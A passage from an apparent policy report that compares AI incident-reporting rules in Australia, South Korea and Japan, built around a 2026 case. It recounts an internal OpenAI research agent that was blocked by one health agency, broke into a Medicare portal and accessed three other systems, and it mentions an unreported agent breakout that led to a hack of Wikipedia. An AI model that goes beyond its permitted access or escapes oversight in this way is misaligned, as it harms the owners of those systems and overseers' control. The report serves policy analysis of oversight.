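Australia, another middle power, did receive a notice from a frontier developer in 2026. Emails and text messages tabled in its parliament show what happened to the notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the order of events.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

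| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
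| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute | 92 |
| 23 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, in a review of billions of past agent runs, and at least another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. A reporting deadline like the one in the Korean draft would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in reporting. If the intrusion had been into a Korean government website and the model had been covered, OpenAI would have had to send the ministry a first notice by 13 August and a final report by 28 August, almost two weeks before it wrote to Australia.

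The email went to an address where the public reports security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Korean draft avoids this problem by naming the ministry as the recipient. Japan's rules do not name an office, so a well-meaning company could easily make the same mistake.

The email's contents were also a problem. As quoted by Information Age, it was about a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Agency staff reasonably began by checking whether the flaw was real. But the agent's behaviour was arguably more important than the flaw. Its task was research, and when one agency's site kept it out, it went on to another's. Repairing Services Australia's portal would not protect the next website that such an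 agent tried. The Korean draft requires the final report, but not the first notice, to explain the cause of an incident, which should reveal some of this behaviour.

A government press release called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", and the company accepted much of the criticism. On 29 September it apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In its favour, the company found the intrusion through its own review, apparently before the agency knew anything was wrong. A government that relied only on reports from victims might therefore never have learned of the incident.

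### Australia's planned rules

Albanese's department, PM&C, led a rapid review of the incident. Its *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, describes a non-public model that carried out "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Officials were to consider what companies should have to report, above what threshold and by what route, and whether existing penalties deter such incidents. The terms cover weaknesses that AI finds as well as incidents it causes, so the review could look at information governments need before any harm occurs.

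On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Albanese went further, announcing a law that would require companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly, maintain security controls at every stage of development and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Developers would also have to carry out risk assessments, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and 김 notes that it has not yet decided exactly whom the duties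 will cover.

The Australian plan could deal with unreleased models better than the Korean act does. According to Xinhua, the standards would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia. A laboratory that sold an older chatbot in Australia might therefore have to let evaluators examine its next model, even if it did not plan to sell that model there. This depends on which models the bill lets evaluators examine and whether they may do so before release.

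The planned incident reports would help less with the closed test. The review also recommended encouraging prompt reports of near misses, which would cover some events that harm nobody. But a model that breaks into a test network at its testers' request has neither misbehaved nor nearly caused an accident. The Australian government would probably learn of that result only through the risk assessments or an independent evaluation.

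South Korea and Japan could both borrow from the recommendation to protect companies that disclose near misses. The protection would be along the lines of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that companies share about cyber incidents. Developers have a reason to write as little as possible if they fear their reports will become evidence against them. Protection would suit Japan particularly well, because its government depends on voluntary answers and could offer companies protection in return.

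Australia is also considering much stronger sanctions than South Korea's fine. The review asked officials to explore criminal penalties for egregious breaches, and an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued for criminal liability because the companies are too wealthy for fines to matter. These ideas are at an early stage. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed law.

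### Notices to Seoul and Tokyo

OpenAI said on 5 September that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on reporting misaligned behaviour, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). It promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, after an unreported breakout in the spring led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. The agencies could include some in Seoul and Tokyo, but OpenAI's description does not name them or show that any agency had been notified of a particular incident.

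OpenAI's reference to working with agencies worldwide is weak evidence that it had sent South Korea or Japan any comparable notice. When OpenAI made the statement, its security team had known about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal for more than three weeks, but the company did not email Services Australia until five days later.

OpenAI had begun briefing some governments on capabilities in April, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* names Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand among them. All four belong, with the United States, to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which does not include South Korea or Japan. Officials in Seoul and Tokyo may have been briefed too. Such a briefing is the best voluntary substitute for a report on an unreleased model, because it can take place before anything goes wrong. But Australia was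 not promptly told about the June intrusion, so a government that is briefed on capabilities in general cannot assume that the company will tell it about a particular event.

If an agent broke into a Korean or Japanese government website and its developer wrote to the local equivalent of the Australian inbox, the email would probably go to the agency that collects reports of software flaws. In South Korea that is the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which works under the ministry. In Japan it is IPA, which also houses the AI safety institute, and the AI Strategic Headquarters can request IPA's documents under Article 25. Officials responsible for AI might therefore learn of the incident faster in Japan than they did in Australia, if somebody at IPA recognised that the email was about an AI model as well as a faulty website.

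Both governments could also get information from allies. Under Article 17 of the Japanese act, the government is to promote international cooperation on AI, and the Australian review was meant to inform work on common standards for reporting safety incidents. In November, however, South Korea's AI Safety Institute apparently still had no reliable procedure for obtaining information about accidents abroad.
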